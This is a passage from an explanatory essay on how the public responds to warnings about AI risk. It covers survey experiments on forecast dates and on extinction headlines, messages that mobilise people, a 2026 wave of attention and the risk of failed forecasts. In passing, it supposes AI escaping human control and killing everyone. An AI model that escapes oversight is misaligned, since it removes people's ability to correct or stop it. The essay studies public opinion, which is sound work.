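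Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss by itself. In UC Merced's news release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the researchers suggest that people may have found this date more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. The result could also be due to chance, because there is no obvious reason why 2060 should worry people more than 2030 if they believe both dates.

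The experiment can rule out large effects better than small ones. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the 0.4 that Liu and colleagues found with their lake graph. A date in a short text appears to have a much smaller effect, at least on opinions about policy.

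Menon and Zhang tested the effect of reading one text once, and they acknowledge that their survey could not track how individuals' views changed over time. They also asked about jobs, and someone who does not want a basic income after reading about automation might still support strict rules on AI that could help make a biological weapon.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from harm that AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. If the editorial was right, warnings of an explosion could leave societies less prepared for discrimination, fraud and job losses.

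Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about either immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

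The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
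| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. The other three rows do not show the consistent declines that should appear if the headlines had also distracted people. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger Study 3. The only changes in the table that remained significant after correction were the two in the first row and the increase of 0.18.

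Participants in every group, even those shown five alarming headlines, also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They thought the two kinds of harm would be about equally serious if they happened.

But the experiments measured private opinions immediately after people had read the headlines. A person can give two dangers a higher rating at once, but space on front pages and time in parliamentary hearings are limited, so extinction warnings could still displace other subjects even if no reader became less concerned about them. To find out, researchers would have to study what editors publish and what officials fund.

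### Messages that move people to act

People can worry about a danger without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about several kinds of AI risk on 1,063 people to find out which might make people politically active. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

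They also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, and only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. Other polls found that around 60% of people worried about losing control of AI. Yet online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the prominent warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news reports about people who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots.

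Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The researchers discuss one apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. Nobody has memories of an AI takeover, but they argue that viewers could connect the film to something real, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

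A survey from spring 2026 gives some support to the explanation about exponential growth. It used METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, this time with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and that the public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, or one doubling in about eight months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, but the public's median forecast for reaching it was 2037.

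Experts also expected the trend to slow, with a median forecast of 2030. So did superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, who forecast 2028. Expecting a slowdown is not necessarily a mistake. But all three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, and the public diverged sharply from the others only when the question required projecting several steps of growth.

The message test has limits as a guide for governments. Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously and want to build public pressure for rules on AI, so they looked for what motivates people rather than what informs them. They hope campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for measures that also reduce catastrophic risks. This might happen if, for example, worried parents supported compulsory safety testing of new models. But parents might be satisfied with age limits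 on chatbots, which would not stop an AI from escaping human control.

### The surge of attention in September 2026

All three experiments took place before public interest in AI risk suddenly grew. Menon and Zhang collected their data in March 2024, Hoes and Gilardi between February and June 2024, and the message test appeared in November 2025. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that they had resigned from Anthropic, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The post had 170 million views when Smith wrote about it five days later. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote in a reply that drew 42 million views that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

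This was a warning about extinction and an intelligence explosion, the kind of message that had done worst in the test a year earlier. Its success makes it harder to argue that most people are psychologically unable to engage with the subject. But the number of views is not the number of people who watched, and it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind about a policy.

The messenger may have made the difference. Menon and Zhang's participants read about unnamed experts and Hoes and Gilardi's read headlines, whereas Coxon had spent three years helping to build AI models and had just given up a job at a leading company. The danger may also have seemed less abstract in 2026 than in 2024, because people had far more experience of capable AI. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the experiments now, attributing the same warning to an anonymous expert in one version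 and to someone who had resigned over the danger in another.

Until somebody does, the older results are better evidence of how people think than of what they believe now. The finding that people can worry about two kinds of harm at once probably still holds, but the finding that a nearer date makes little difference could be outdated, because the AI that seemed implausibly close to participants in 2024 is now part of many people's work.

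### Crying wolf

If an explosion does not come when forecasters expect it, people may ignore later warnings. In titotal's scenario *Slopworld 2035*, people ignore the AI safety movement's warnings for this reason. Something similar happened in reality after 1973, when few experts still expected human-level AI soon, though lost funding and slow progress also contributed.

Failed forecasts about technology are common both among people who expect explosive progress and among people who doubt it. Fisher and Severini point out that the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a leading critic of the idea of a singularity, expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. People are more likely to remember failed warnings of disaster, because those warnings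 are more frightening than a prediction about internet use.

A single miss should not destroy a careful forecaster's credibility, but repeated misses should count for a great deal. Suppose someone trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally, and that Kokotajlo gives an explosion before 2029 a chance of exactly 50%, while Erdil gives it 20%. If 2029 begins without one, that person's trust in Kokotajlo should fall from 50% to 38%. After three misses of the same kind, it should be about 20%.

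The public may judge a forecast more harshly, because people often leave out the probabilities when they repeat it. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and many people will treat the end of that year as the test of everything in the scenario. They may overlook that it described one possible future, or that some of its concerns do not depend on the date.

The evidence on whether this has already happened is indirect. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60% after almost three years of prominent warnings, although other polls were more mixed. The response to Coxon also suggests that people had not stopped listening. But most of those warnings did not name a date that had since passed, so this evidence is about whether people tire of repeated warnings, not how they react to a failed prediction.

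Menon and Zhang may have unintentionally made a better test possible. In 2024 they told one group of Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, and gave other groups a date of 2030 or 2060. If they can still reach the participants, they could ask in 2027 whether the first group trusts new forecasts less than the others do. The answer might depend on whether participants think the prediction failed, since AI has affected some office work but has not replaced teachers and nurses.

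A warning can also look false because people acted on it, as in Petr Jedlička's social singularity. If companies had slowed down in response to Amodei's appeal and no explosion had come by 2029, some people would have concluded there had never been any danger. Forecasters can reduce this risk by publishing what they expect both if developers slow down and if they don't.

People who warn of an explosion can also tie their warnings to events instead of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear sign that an explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Their main aim is to stop people from getting used to a series of small advances, but a warning tied to such a sign would also not expire at the end of a particular year. People would still have to agree on how to measure the sign, which has already proved difficult with Anthropic's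 threshold for acceleration.
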